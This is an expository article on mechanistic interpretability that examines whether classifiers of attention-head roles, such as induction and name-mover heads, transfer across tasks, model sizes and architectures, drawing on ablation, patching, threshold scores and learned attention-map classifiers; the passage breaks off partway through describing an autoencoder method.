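# Do Classifiers of Component Roles Transfer Across Tasks, Model Sizes and Architectures?

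## Attention heads, their roles, and what it means for a role classifier to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a neural network compute its outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, small units that carry information from one place in a text to another. A large model contains thousands of them, and researchers have examined a few closely enough to name their roles. An "induction head" continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text, and a "name-mover head" copies a person's name from the prompt to the output.

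Finding a head's role by hand is slow, and the work must be repeated for each new model. This has led to interest in role classifiers, which are rules or small trained programs that take measurements of a head and return a role label. Some of the best-documented labels come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, but the models people most want to understand are far larger and often built differently. The usefulness of a classifier that works on one model and task therefore depends largely on whether it still gives correct labels on others. Stating that question precisely requires explaining what a head is, what evidence supports a role label, and what it could mean for heads in two different models to be "the same".

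### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token the model keeps a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small), which starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Layers exchange information by reading from the stream and adding to it, and the stream itself does no processing.

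A layer has two blocks. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately, and the attention block moves information between tokens. Since every block adds, the whole computation unrolls into a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in their survey of the field:

final vector = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

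A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

The attention output is a sum too. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, 144 in all, and the heads of a layer run in parallel without seeing one another's results. Textbook descriptions stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running every head alone, with its own slice of the matrix, and adding up. That is why it makes sense to ask what a single head does. For one head, the output at position *i* is

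output(*i*) = Σⱼ A(*i*, *j*) · W_O W_V x(*j*)

where x(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j* and A(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*.

The query-key part of a head determines where it attends. Each position produces a query vector and a key vector, and the better a query matches an earlier position's key, the larger the share of attention that position receives. The shares sum to one. The output-value part, the matrix product W_O W_V, determines what the head writes into the residual stream from the positions it attends to. If a model made only of attention layers is run once to save its attention patterns and again with those patterns frozen, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens. Calling a head a "name mover" describes both parts, but attention weights are direct evidence only about the query-key part.

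### Ablation and activation patching

Looking at a head is a way to guess its role. To test the guess, researchers interfere with it.

The simplest way to interfere with a component is ablation, which removes its contribution. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the roughly constant part of the component's usual output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and suspected this was why. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. What mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. Theirs kept the grammar of the test sentences but used three unrelated names, so the average removed information about which name a head was carrying but kept the information that it was carrying a name.

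Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter picks a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it and saves the internal activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single head, with its saved value from the Louvre run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every head or layer maps where the model carries that information. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the map would instead show where the model carries information about the language.

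Patching results also depend on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one shows which components suffice to restore a behaviour, while copying from the corrupted prompt into the working one shows which components the behaviour needs. The two methods can identify different components. If a behaviour requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it because B still works. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompts that produced them. A role label based on patching therefore describes a head on a particular distribution of text and may not hold elsewhere.

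A finer variant, path patching, changes only what one component sends to one other component. Researchers can use it to trace a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour.

### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence. In a text of the form A B … A, where A and B are tokens, B is a sensible guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP blocks predict B.

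1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends one step back, to A, and writes information about A into B's vector. That vector now holds both "I am B" and "A came before me".
2. In the second layer, at the later A, the induction head's query searches for a position whose key says "A came before me". It finds B.
3. The output-value part of the induction head copies what it attended to, which raises the logit of B.

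The key is shifted because matching A against A directly would lead the head to the earlier A, which doesn't help predict what comes next. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect. A and B need not be familiar words, since the heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens. A one-layer model cannot build this circuit because the induction head has to read the output of a head in an earlier layer.

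Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later turned the finding into a definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The definition includes no conditions on a previous-token head or on weights.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

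The second standard example is larger and messier. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues tested over 100,000 such sentences, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. They then traced the behaviour back from the output to 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers write a head as layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

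| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
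| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly idle; take over if the name movers fail |

So the circuit notices which name occurs twice, suppresses it, and copies the one that remains. (The S stands for subject, here John.)

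The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the correct name. When Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names through the heads' output-value matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the S-inhibition heads is also good. They pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and when both were reversed, the model's output favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that repeats "John" did not raise it.

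Other labels are less reliable. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. The backup class consists of the eight otherwise unlabelled heads whose effect exceeded a threshold of 2% once the name movers were removed, and only four of them behave much like name movers. The backup heads still matter. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by only 5%, because other heads compensated, and an experimenter with only that number would have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. The 26 heads together reproduce 87% of the full model's preference, yet a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently. These problems carry over to any classifier that uses the labels as ground truth.

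Negative name movers have much the same attention behaviour as name movers but the opposite effect on the output, so a classifier that sees only attention will struggle to separate them. The induction heads' output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John", which the S-inhibition heads then use. The original description of induction heads does not mention this role, so the label, though correct by the usual test on random tokens, is not enough to work out what the heads contribute to this task.

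### Role classifiers and the shifts they face

A role classifier is a function *f* from features to a label. The features might be attention statistics, entries of the weight matrices, or the results of ablations. The label is one of a fixed set of roles, usually including "none of these". The function can be a simple rule, such as "call the head a previous-token head if it gives more than half its attention to the token before", or a neural network with many parameters. *f* is fixed using some model and some set of texts, and several things can change after that.

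New prompts for the same task are the mildest change, because the head's weights stay the same and only its measured features change. A new task also leaves the weights unchanged, but the head's function may differ. For example, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that a group of heads in Pythia-410M worked against the correct answer in one task and supported it in another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles from attention statistics on its own task's inputs instead of borrowing labels from earlier work, on the grounds that a head's role depends on the input distribution.

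A new random seed changes every weight but not the architecture or training data. A new size changes the number of layers and heads, and perhaps how finely work is divided among them. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a few heads again drove the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. A new model family, such as Llama instead of GPT-2, has different training data, a different tokenizer, and often a different position encoding. A new architecture can change the head itself. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and some models have no attention heads at all, so the classifier has no input.

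### Recurrence is not transfer

Role recurrence is easy to confuse with classifier transfer. Role recurrence means that heads with a given role also exist in another model, regardless of how they were found. Classifier transfer means that a classifier fixed on one model correctly labels the heads of another without refitting.

Induction heads recur across model sizes, but the test first used to detect them did not carry over to larger models as a working tool. In their small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues could recognise induction heads from the eigenvalues of certain weight matrices, which summarise whether a head matches and copies tokens. Olsson and colleagues then moved on to larger models with MLP blocks, where such weight analysis is much more complicated, so they gave up the eigenvalue test as a definition and identified the heads by their behaviour on random sequences.

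Models that store a token's position in the residual stream can also form an induction head in a second way. A head in an earlier layer finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. A detector that searches the weights for the shifted key used in the two-layer circuit would miss this induction head, even though the head attends to B and promotes B as it should.

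A classifier may also make the opposite error and report a role that is not there, because it finds its familiar pattern in a head that does some other job. Telling these cases apart requires labels for the new model's heads that do not come from the classifier. Without them, a count such as "12 induction heads found" measures neither whether the role recurs in the new model nor whether the classifier transfers to it. A count of zero is also ambiguous, because the role may be absent or the classifier may have missed it.

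### Why "head 9.9" means nothing outside GPT-2 small

Heads in the same position can have different roles in different models, even when the models share the same design and training data. Head 9.9 is a name mover in GPT-2 small, but it may not be one in another model, so we still need a classifier to find the name movers there.

A head's position within its layer is arbitrary because the layer adds its heads' outputs together, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Swapping heads 3 and 9, together with all their weights, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Twelve heads allow about 479 million equivalent orderings per layer, and random initialization determines which one a model ends up with. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point, with an exception for unusual designs that impose a spatial layout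 on the heads. Careful comparisons therefore avoid matching heads by position. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement in several languages, never compares head coordinates across architectures or checkpoints.

The layer number, by contrast, carries some information about a head's role, because layer 9 runs after layer 8 and can use its results. An induction head, for example, cannot come before the previous-token head it depends on. How much information the layer number carries is an empirical question.

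### Five ways for two heads to correspond

Trott proposes five axes of correspondence for deciding whether two heads in different models are the same, since their addresses don't help. The approach borrows from neuroscience, where researchers speak of cell types even though no two brains match cell for cell. For induction heads, the claims might be as follows.

- *Functional*: the heads do the same job. "Every model in the sample has heads that complete A B … A with B."
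- *Developmental*: they form at a similar point in training. "Induction heads appear in each model after about 2 billion tokens."
- *Positional*: they sit at a similar depth, in absolute or relative terms. "Induction heads lie about halfway up each model."
- *Relational*: they interact with other components in the same way. "Induction heads read what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer."
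- *Configurational*: they share a geometric structure. "The weights of induction heads occupy the same region of weight space in each model."

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement can be informative, for instance when two models develop the same role at different times. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, but other roles may not. Trott measured previous-token attention and found more regularity in when previous-token heads form than in where they form.

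The axes also help show which kind of correspondence a classifier relies on. Its label is a claim about function, but its inputs seldom measure function directly. A classifier that uses layer depth as a feature relies on positional correspondence. One that uses weights relies on configurational correspondence, or on relational correspondence if it examines how heads connect. Attention patterns are closer to function because they are part of what a head does, but Trott considers them necessary and not sufficient evidence of function, and the negative name movers support this.

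### Universality, weak and strong

Any hope of transfer rests on the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks with similar training learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in work on image models. They suggested that if it held in full, researchers could catalogue the parts of networks in something like a periodic table, but if it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each one from scratch.

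Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Under the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Under the weak form, models share common principles, but each implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary way.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to analyze completely. The task was to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and name the result. They found that the networks translate each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and read the answer off the product. Several families of matrices work for this, and which families a network learned, how many, and in what order all varied with the random seed. Their main network learned two of the six non-trivial families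 they tracked. They took these results as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

Even the weak result has been challenged. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work on the same kind of task that found a different type of circuit, which undermines the claim that all these networks run one algorithm. It looks instead for similarity at a more abstract level, in the whole network's strategy. It also notes, with some justification, that "universality" can refer to features, neuron roles, circuits or algorithms, and that researchers rarely specify which. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines modular addition, where an earlier study seemed to show networks learning quite different circuits, and concludes that universality may hold after all. For language models, Barez and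 colleagues see support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. They consider the strong form less well supported because much of the evidence for it relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

If weak universality holds, there is reason to expect roles to recur across models, but much less reason to expect classifiers to transfer. A classifier identifies a role only by its measurable signature, which depends on how the role is implemented, and weak universality allows implementations to vary. A classifier can transfer to a model with different weights or a different circuit, but only if the role produces the same signature there, and at a similar strength if the classifier uses a threshold.

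## Detecting a role with a hand-written score and a threshold

The simplest role classifiers score a head's behaviour with a hand-written formula and assign a label using a hand-set threshold. They need no training, and the formula runs unchanged on any model with attention heads, so these scores are natural first candidates for transfer. But small choices in the formula can change the labels substantially.

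### The standard scores

Most detectors of induction heads feed the model random tokens and then repeat them. Random tokens have no grammar and form no familiar phrases, so a head that attends to the right place has almost certainly found it by matching the repeat. The prefix-matching score, often called the induction score, measures how much attention goes there. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as follows for N random tokens shown twice:

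prefix-matching score = (1/N) Σ A(*i*, *i* − N + 1), for *i* from N + 1 to 2N

A(*i*, *j*) is again the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. Position *i* − N holds the earlier copy of the current token, so position *i* − N + 1 holds the token that followed it.

In the shorter text A B C A B, the second A is at position 4, and its target is the first B, at position 2. The second B is at position 5, and its target is C, at position 3. If a head's attention to the target is 0.7 from position 4 and 0.5 from position 5, its score is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6.

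It is easy to misplace the target by one position, so a detector built from a description in words instead of the formula may detect a different role. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which tracks these scores during training, describes prefix matching as attention from the second A back to the first A, which is what a duplicate-token head does. Olsson and colleagues corrected their own wording in September 2022, but they still wrote that the head attends to tokens "followed by" the current one. Their next sentence correctly names the token that induction would predict.

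The previous-token score is the average of A(*i*, *i* − 1). Versions of this score also differ in which positions they count. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* uses only the last token of each of 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens.

Both scores describe where a head attends. The copying score describes what it writes. Aoyama and colleagues multiply the head's output by the unembedding, which gives its direct contribution to the logit of every token. They centre these contributions and keep only the positive ones, c⁺, for the tokens in the test sequence:

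copying score = c⁺(target) / Σ c⁺(other tokens in the sequence)

This score counts only the direct path from the head to the output, so it misses any effect a head has through later heads, which is how the induction heads in the IOI circuit work. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses the name "copying score" for a different quantity, which is based on the eigenvalues of the head's weights and equals 1 for an ideal copying head. A threshold chosen for one of these scores therefore does not apply to the other.

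### Comparing a head with a template

TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, builds the same idea into a general tool. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* compares a head's attention matrix A with a template D of the same size. The template usually has a 1 wherever an ideal head would attend and a 0 everywhere else. The library has ready-made templates for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, and users can supply their own. It offers two ways to compare the matrices, where *n* is the number of tokens:

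"mul" = Σ A(*i*, *j*) D(*i*, *j*) / Σ A(*i*, *j*)

"abs" = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |A(*i*, *j*) − D(*i*, *j*)|

The default measure, "mul", is the fraction of the head's attention that falls on the template. The "abs" measure runs from −1 to 1 and allows finer predictions. For example, if the template predicts 0.2 of the attention on one token and 0.8 on another, a head that splits its attention evenly between them loses points under "abs" but not under "mul".

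The head in the A B C A B example scored 0.6 for prefix matching. Under "mul" it scores 1.2/5 = 0.24, because the first three tokens have no induction target but their attention still counts in the denominator. For the same reason, even a perfect induction head can't score above 0.5 on a sequence shown twice. The library also has an option to leave out attention to the first token. If the example head puts all its remaining attention there, turning this option on raises its score to 1.2/1.2 = 1. So the same head on the same text can score 0.24, 0.6 or 1 depending on how it is scored, and a threshold of 0.3 would reject it only in the first case.

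### Where to put the threshold

Olsson and colleagues measured a continuum of scores, with a subset of heads well above chance, and did not define a sharp boundary, so later users have had to pick one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone, on 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B (around 30) score 0.3 or more, and the best reach 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to pass thresholds on both prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do. The two models are closely related but different, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Still, the number of induction heads found in Llama clearly depends on the rule used to count them.

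The second study used the detector to check that its ten "opinion heads", which become active when a user's message names an answer, were not ordinary induction heads. None of the ten passed both thresholds, but this is strong evidence only if the detector rarely misses induction heads.

Detecting induction heads by prefix matching alone can fail in larger models. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. A detector without the copying test would label them as induction heads, a transfer failure that someone working only on small models would probably never see. The argument for dropping the test is that high prefix-matching scores already single out induction heads, while many less relevant heads copy. Aoyama and colleagues also found the two scores highly correlated in their GPT-2 and Pythia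 models, and mostly report only prefix matching.

A head's score also depends on the input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored the heads of SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture. Mostly the same heads scored high each time, but their scores varied. A fixed threshold could therefore give different labels even if the ranking stayed the same. Olsson and colleagues report that accidentally leaving the start-of-sequence token out of their copying test gave abnormally low scores to some heads that matched prefixes on real text.

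### Behavioural and mechanistic induction heads

All these scores test behaviour on artificial text. People often use "induction head" more narrowly, to mean the two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out in small models. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a blog post, distinguishes a *mechanistic* induction head, which reads from a previous-token head as in that mechanism, from a *behavioural* one, which scores highly on repeated random tokens. Every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but the reverse does not hold.

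The mechanism is incomplete even for the small models it came from. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised versions. For previous-token heads, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would cause. For induction heads, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The label "induction head" therefore leaves out a quarter or more of what those heads' attention contributes, far more than "previous-token head" does.

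The best example of this confusion is in GPT-2 small. Its name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% of heads on both prefix matching and copying, and so are 5.5 and 6.9, which Wang and colleagues labelled induction heads. A detector with its thresholds at the top 10% would give all four heads the same label. But in the IOI circuit, 5.5 and 6.9 help locate the repeated name, while the name movers copy the other name to the output.

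Is the detector wrong here? By the behavioural definition it isn't, because 9.6 and 9.9 really do continue repeated random sequences. The post suggests that some heads do complicated things with ordinary text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave them nothing else to work with. On that reading the score measures what a head *can* do, and the mistake is to infer what it *usually* does. The post's author also mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction tests, so a low score doesn't show that a head ignores earlier text either. (Whether the score also misses looser, "fuzzy" forms of induction is a separate problem.)

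The behavioural definition assumes nothing about the mechanism, which is a large advantage for transfer. Tom Lieberum applied it to public models and found candidates such as head 21.20 in GPT-2 XL and 12.0 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In these heads, when a paragraph of Harry Potter appeared twice, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token after its counterpart in the first. This confirms the attention pattern on real text, but it doesn't show that the heads do nothing else.

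### Xu's three-step recipe

When scores are ambiguous, researchers can add an intervention. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) combines a general search for specialised heads, a screen for particular attention patterns, and an ablation.

The first step looks for heads whose output depends on the content of the text. Xu runs the model on many texts, records one head's output at a chosen position in each, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. With σᵢ the singular values of this matrix,

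participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

This ratio is roughly the number of independent directions a head's outputs use. It is 1 for a head that always writes the same vector, and 2 for a head whose outputs divide equally between two perpendicular directions. Xu adds up the excess over 1 across training checkpoints, weighted by the logarithm of training length, so that heads whose ratio stays high rank first. This method needs no labels, and in an experiment with six random seeds it picked out different heads in each run.

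But a high participation ratio doesn't identify a role. In Pythia-410M, only 3 of the 11 heads that passed the later induction screen ranked in the top 30 by this measure. In models of about a billion parameters, general-purpose heads from the first two layers tend to rank highest.

The second step assigns the labels. The model reads 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each made of random filler, a pair A B, more filler, and A again. Xu measures each head's attention from the final A to the targets of six classes: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self (the current position) and local (two to five positions back). Dividing this attention by a baseline gives a selectivity such as "50×". A head needs 30× to receive a class label. To enter the circuit for ablation, it needs 50× for induction or 100× for previous-token attention.

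The labels come from a single query position. When Xu repeated the classification at five positions in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, about a fifth of the previous-token and self labels changed.

The third step sets the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measures how often the model still predicts B. A matched-random control removes the same number of other heads from the same layers. A second control removes every head in those layers to show the largest effect one could expect.

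### The baseline in the selectivity formula

The second step depends on what "50×" means, and here the published definition does not match the published numbers. Xu prints the formula as

selectivity = attention to target / (1/(T − k))

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. Dividing by 1/(T − k) is the same as multiplying by T − k. Attention can't exceed 1, so with 256 tokens and one target the selectivity can't exceed 255. Yet Xu reports 681× for an induction head in the GPT-2-style model and 98 million for previous-token head 3.5 in Pythia 1B.

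The numbers make sense if the baseline is the same head's measured attention to other positions, not a constant. Other parts of the work support this. For a small model, Xu tabulates measured attention to "uniform-other" positions, labels that column the baseline, and divides by it. Xu also switched to higher numerical precision for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because baseline attention became too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which would not have happened with a constant 1/255.

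If "other" covers every non-target position, and the target receives a share *a* of the attention, the formula becomes

selectivity = *a*(T − k) / (1 − *a*)

This has no upper limit. Head 3.5 scored 98 million because all but about three millionths of its attention went to the previous token. The two formulas differ less near the thresholds. To reach 50×, a head needs about 16% of its attention on the target with the measured baseline and about 20% with the printed one. A screen reimplemented from the printed formula would miss the heads between those two percentages.

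Both versions also depend on the length of the text. A head that gives its target 10% of its attention has a selectivity of about 28× with 256 tokens and 114× with 1,024. A 50× threshold can therefore transfer between models only if the test sequences are the same length, as they were in Xu's comparison.

### Moving one threshold to three other models

Xu set the 50× threshold on Pythia-410M, where removing all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to zero. Xu then applied it to three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, which is from the same family; OLMo 1B, which has a design closer to Llama and different training data; and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. To check the threshold, Xu tried values from 2× to 100× in each model. The counts of correct predictions below are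 calculated from the reported percentages and the 2,000 test sequences.

| Model | Heads at 50× or more | Correct before ablation | Correct after | Effect captured | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 94% | 10–30× (11 to 6 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 95% | 100× or more (2 heads) |
| OLMoE | 4 | 96 | 0 | 100% | 30–50× (4 heads) |

This is a modest success for classifier transfer. A threshold chosen on one model identified heads that mattered in three others, two of them from outside that model's family. It fell within the best range for OLMoE. It also captured most of the effect in Pythia 1B and OLMo, although a lower threshold was best for Pythia 1B and a higher one for OLMo. But the models could barely do the task in the first place, and OLMo's 95% is 19 sequences out of 20.

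The random controls also gave inconsistent results. Removing random heads from the same layers slightly raised accuracy in Pythia 1B and more than doubled it in OLMo. In OLMoE, it cut accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, which is most of the drop seen when the selected heads were removed. Xu attributes this to the many other induction-related heads in those layers. The result for OLMoE was clearer on ordinary web text, where removing the selected heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

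A single random draw can also mislead. In Xu's control for a looser 10× screen in Pythia 1B, the original draw raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, but eight further draws ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu found no consistent explanation.

"Effect captured" measures whether the screen missed important heads, but not whether it picked up heads that don't belong. In OLMo, two heads above 100× account for the whole measured drop. The 50× threshold adds a third head, 12.8, and removing it causes no further drop. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), which studies four more complex tasks, lists that same head among OLMo's top five name-mover candidates. OLMoE's head 12.14 is in both groups too, so the overlap seen in GPT-2 small also occurs in other models.

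Ablation shows that the removed heads matter for the task, but not which role they have. Removing the previous-token heads reduced induction accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE, because induction heads need the previous-token heads' output. Only the attention pattern distinguishes previous-token heads from induction heads.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) also estimates how high selectivity can go by accident, by scoring heads on random targets. In the final Pythia 1B checkpoint, 99% of these scores were below about 2×, so 50× is far above ordinary noise. But the highest was 482×, more than the 182× of the model's best induction head. Such accidents are rare, but a screen that relies on a single maximum could select a head because of one.

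### When most heads attend to the first token

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. This interferes with one common way of labeling heads, which Xu calls best-class ranking: score the head on every class and assign it the highest-scoring one. The method works when the classes are roughly balanced, but in the final checkpoints of the three larger models it labels 54% of heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo as first-token heads.

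A head can be both an induction head and an attention sink. In Pythia-410M, head 11.14 has a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for induction. Best-class ranking therefore labels it a first-token head, yet removing it alone halves accuracy on the induction test. In Pythia 1B, all eight heads of layer 4 are in the first-token class by Xu's counts, including head 4.4, the most selective induction head in the model. The errors also depend on depth. The first two layers had no first-token heads at any checkpoint of the three models, while the middle layers, which contain many induction heads, had the most.

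Xu's remedy is to screen for one role at a time and accept every head above that role's threshold, whatever its other scores. Xu recommends this when at least 70% of the heads count as first-token heads, but also uses it for Pythia 1B, which is below 70%. The classes then no longer compete for each head, so heads such as 4.4 and 11.14 get their induction label back.

An attention sink can still affect the score itself. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, 5% to the induction target, and spreads the last 5% over the rest of a 256-token text. Its selectivity is about 13× if the baseline includes the first token and 254× if it doesn't, so the choice of baseline determines whether the head passes a 50× test. With only 0.05 of its attention on the target, the head would fall far short of a prefix-matching threshold of 0.3.

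## Classifiers learned from attention patterns

A hand-written score finds only the pattern it was designed to find, and its author also has to choose a baseline and a threshold. A classifier learns these from examples. In principle, it can also recognise mixed or irregular patterns that nobody has written a formula for. But it may also learn quirks of the model the examples came from, and then fail on other models.

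### Why attention maps, and what shifts them

A head's attention matrix, drawn as a picture, is usually called an attention map. For a text of T tokens, the map has T rows and T columns, whatever the width of the model. By contrast, a classifier built for the 768-number output vectors of GPT-2 small's heads can't accept the longer vectors of a bigger model. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, name the maps' consistent size across models as one of their main advantages. Researchers can also treat a map as a greyscale image and borrow methods from image recognition.

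Maps of the same size can still differ for reasons unrelated to a head's role. If one tokenizer keeps a word whole and another splits it in two, the second map gains a row and a column, which shifts everything after that word. A longer prompt enlarges the map and may spread the attention more thinly. An attention sink puts most of the weight in the first column and leaves the informative part of the image almost black. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) derives stable attention patterns partly from rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, so a model with a different position encoding might produce a different map for the same role.

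### Five shapes in BERT

An early learned classifier dealt with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole text at once, so its tokens attend both forwards and backwards. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked through its attention maps and saw five recurring shapes:

- vertical stripes, mostly from attention to the marker tokens that open the input and separate its sentences
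- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence
- "heterogeneous" maps, meaning everything else

They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a small image classifier with eight convolutional layers. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the annotated maps (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They mention no separate test set, so accuracy on new maps may be lower.

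Kovaleva and colleagues then used the classifier to estimate how common each shape was in copies of BERT fine-tuned for different language tasks, with up to 1,000 examples per task. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on one paraphrase task to 61% on another. This is a limited kind of transfer, across tasks and fine-tuned copies of one model. But we can't tell from a single F1 score whether the classifier was equally good on every task, so some of that range could be classification error.

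The five classes describe the shape of a head's attention pattern, which is weak evidence of its role. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) found the same five shapes, then measured how much each *input* token contributed to what a head gathered. By this measure, the stripes and diagonals largely disappeared, and those heads resembled the heterogeneous ones. Only the blocks remained, and only in the first four layers. The patterns changed because, by the middle of the network, each position's vector already mixes information from many tokens, so attending to a position is no longer the same as attending to the word there.

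A fixed list of classes is also a problem when the classifier is applied to new material. *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model* (2020) describes attention maps from a BERT adapted to searching tables. The maps included all five shapes, as well as some that looked like scatter plots. Kovaleva's classifier would have to put the scatter-plot maps in an existing class, most naturally "heterogeneous", so its output would not show that the pattern was new.

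### Learning the patterns without labels

Katzy and colleagues avoid the fixed list by training without labels. Their system, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern Masked Autoencoder), learns to fill in missing parts of attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

1. The StarCoder2 model reads a Java file with a few tokens missing and predicts them. Katzy and colleagues cut every input to exactly 256 tokens, keep only maps from correct predictions, and sample a quarter of the heads in each layer.
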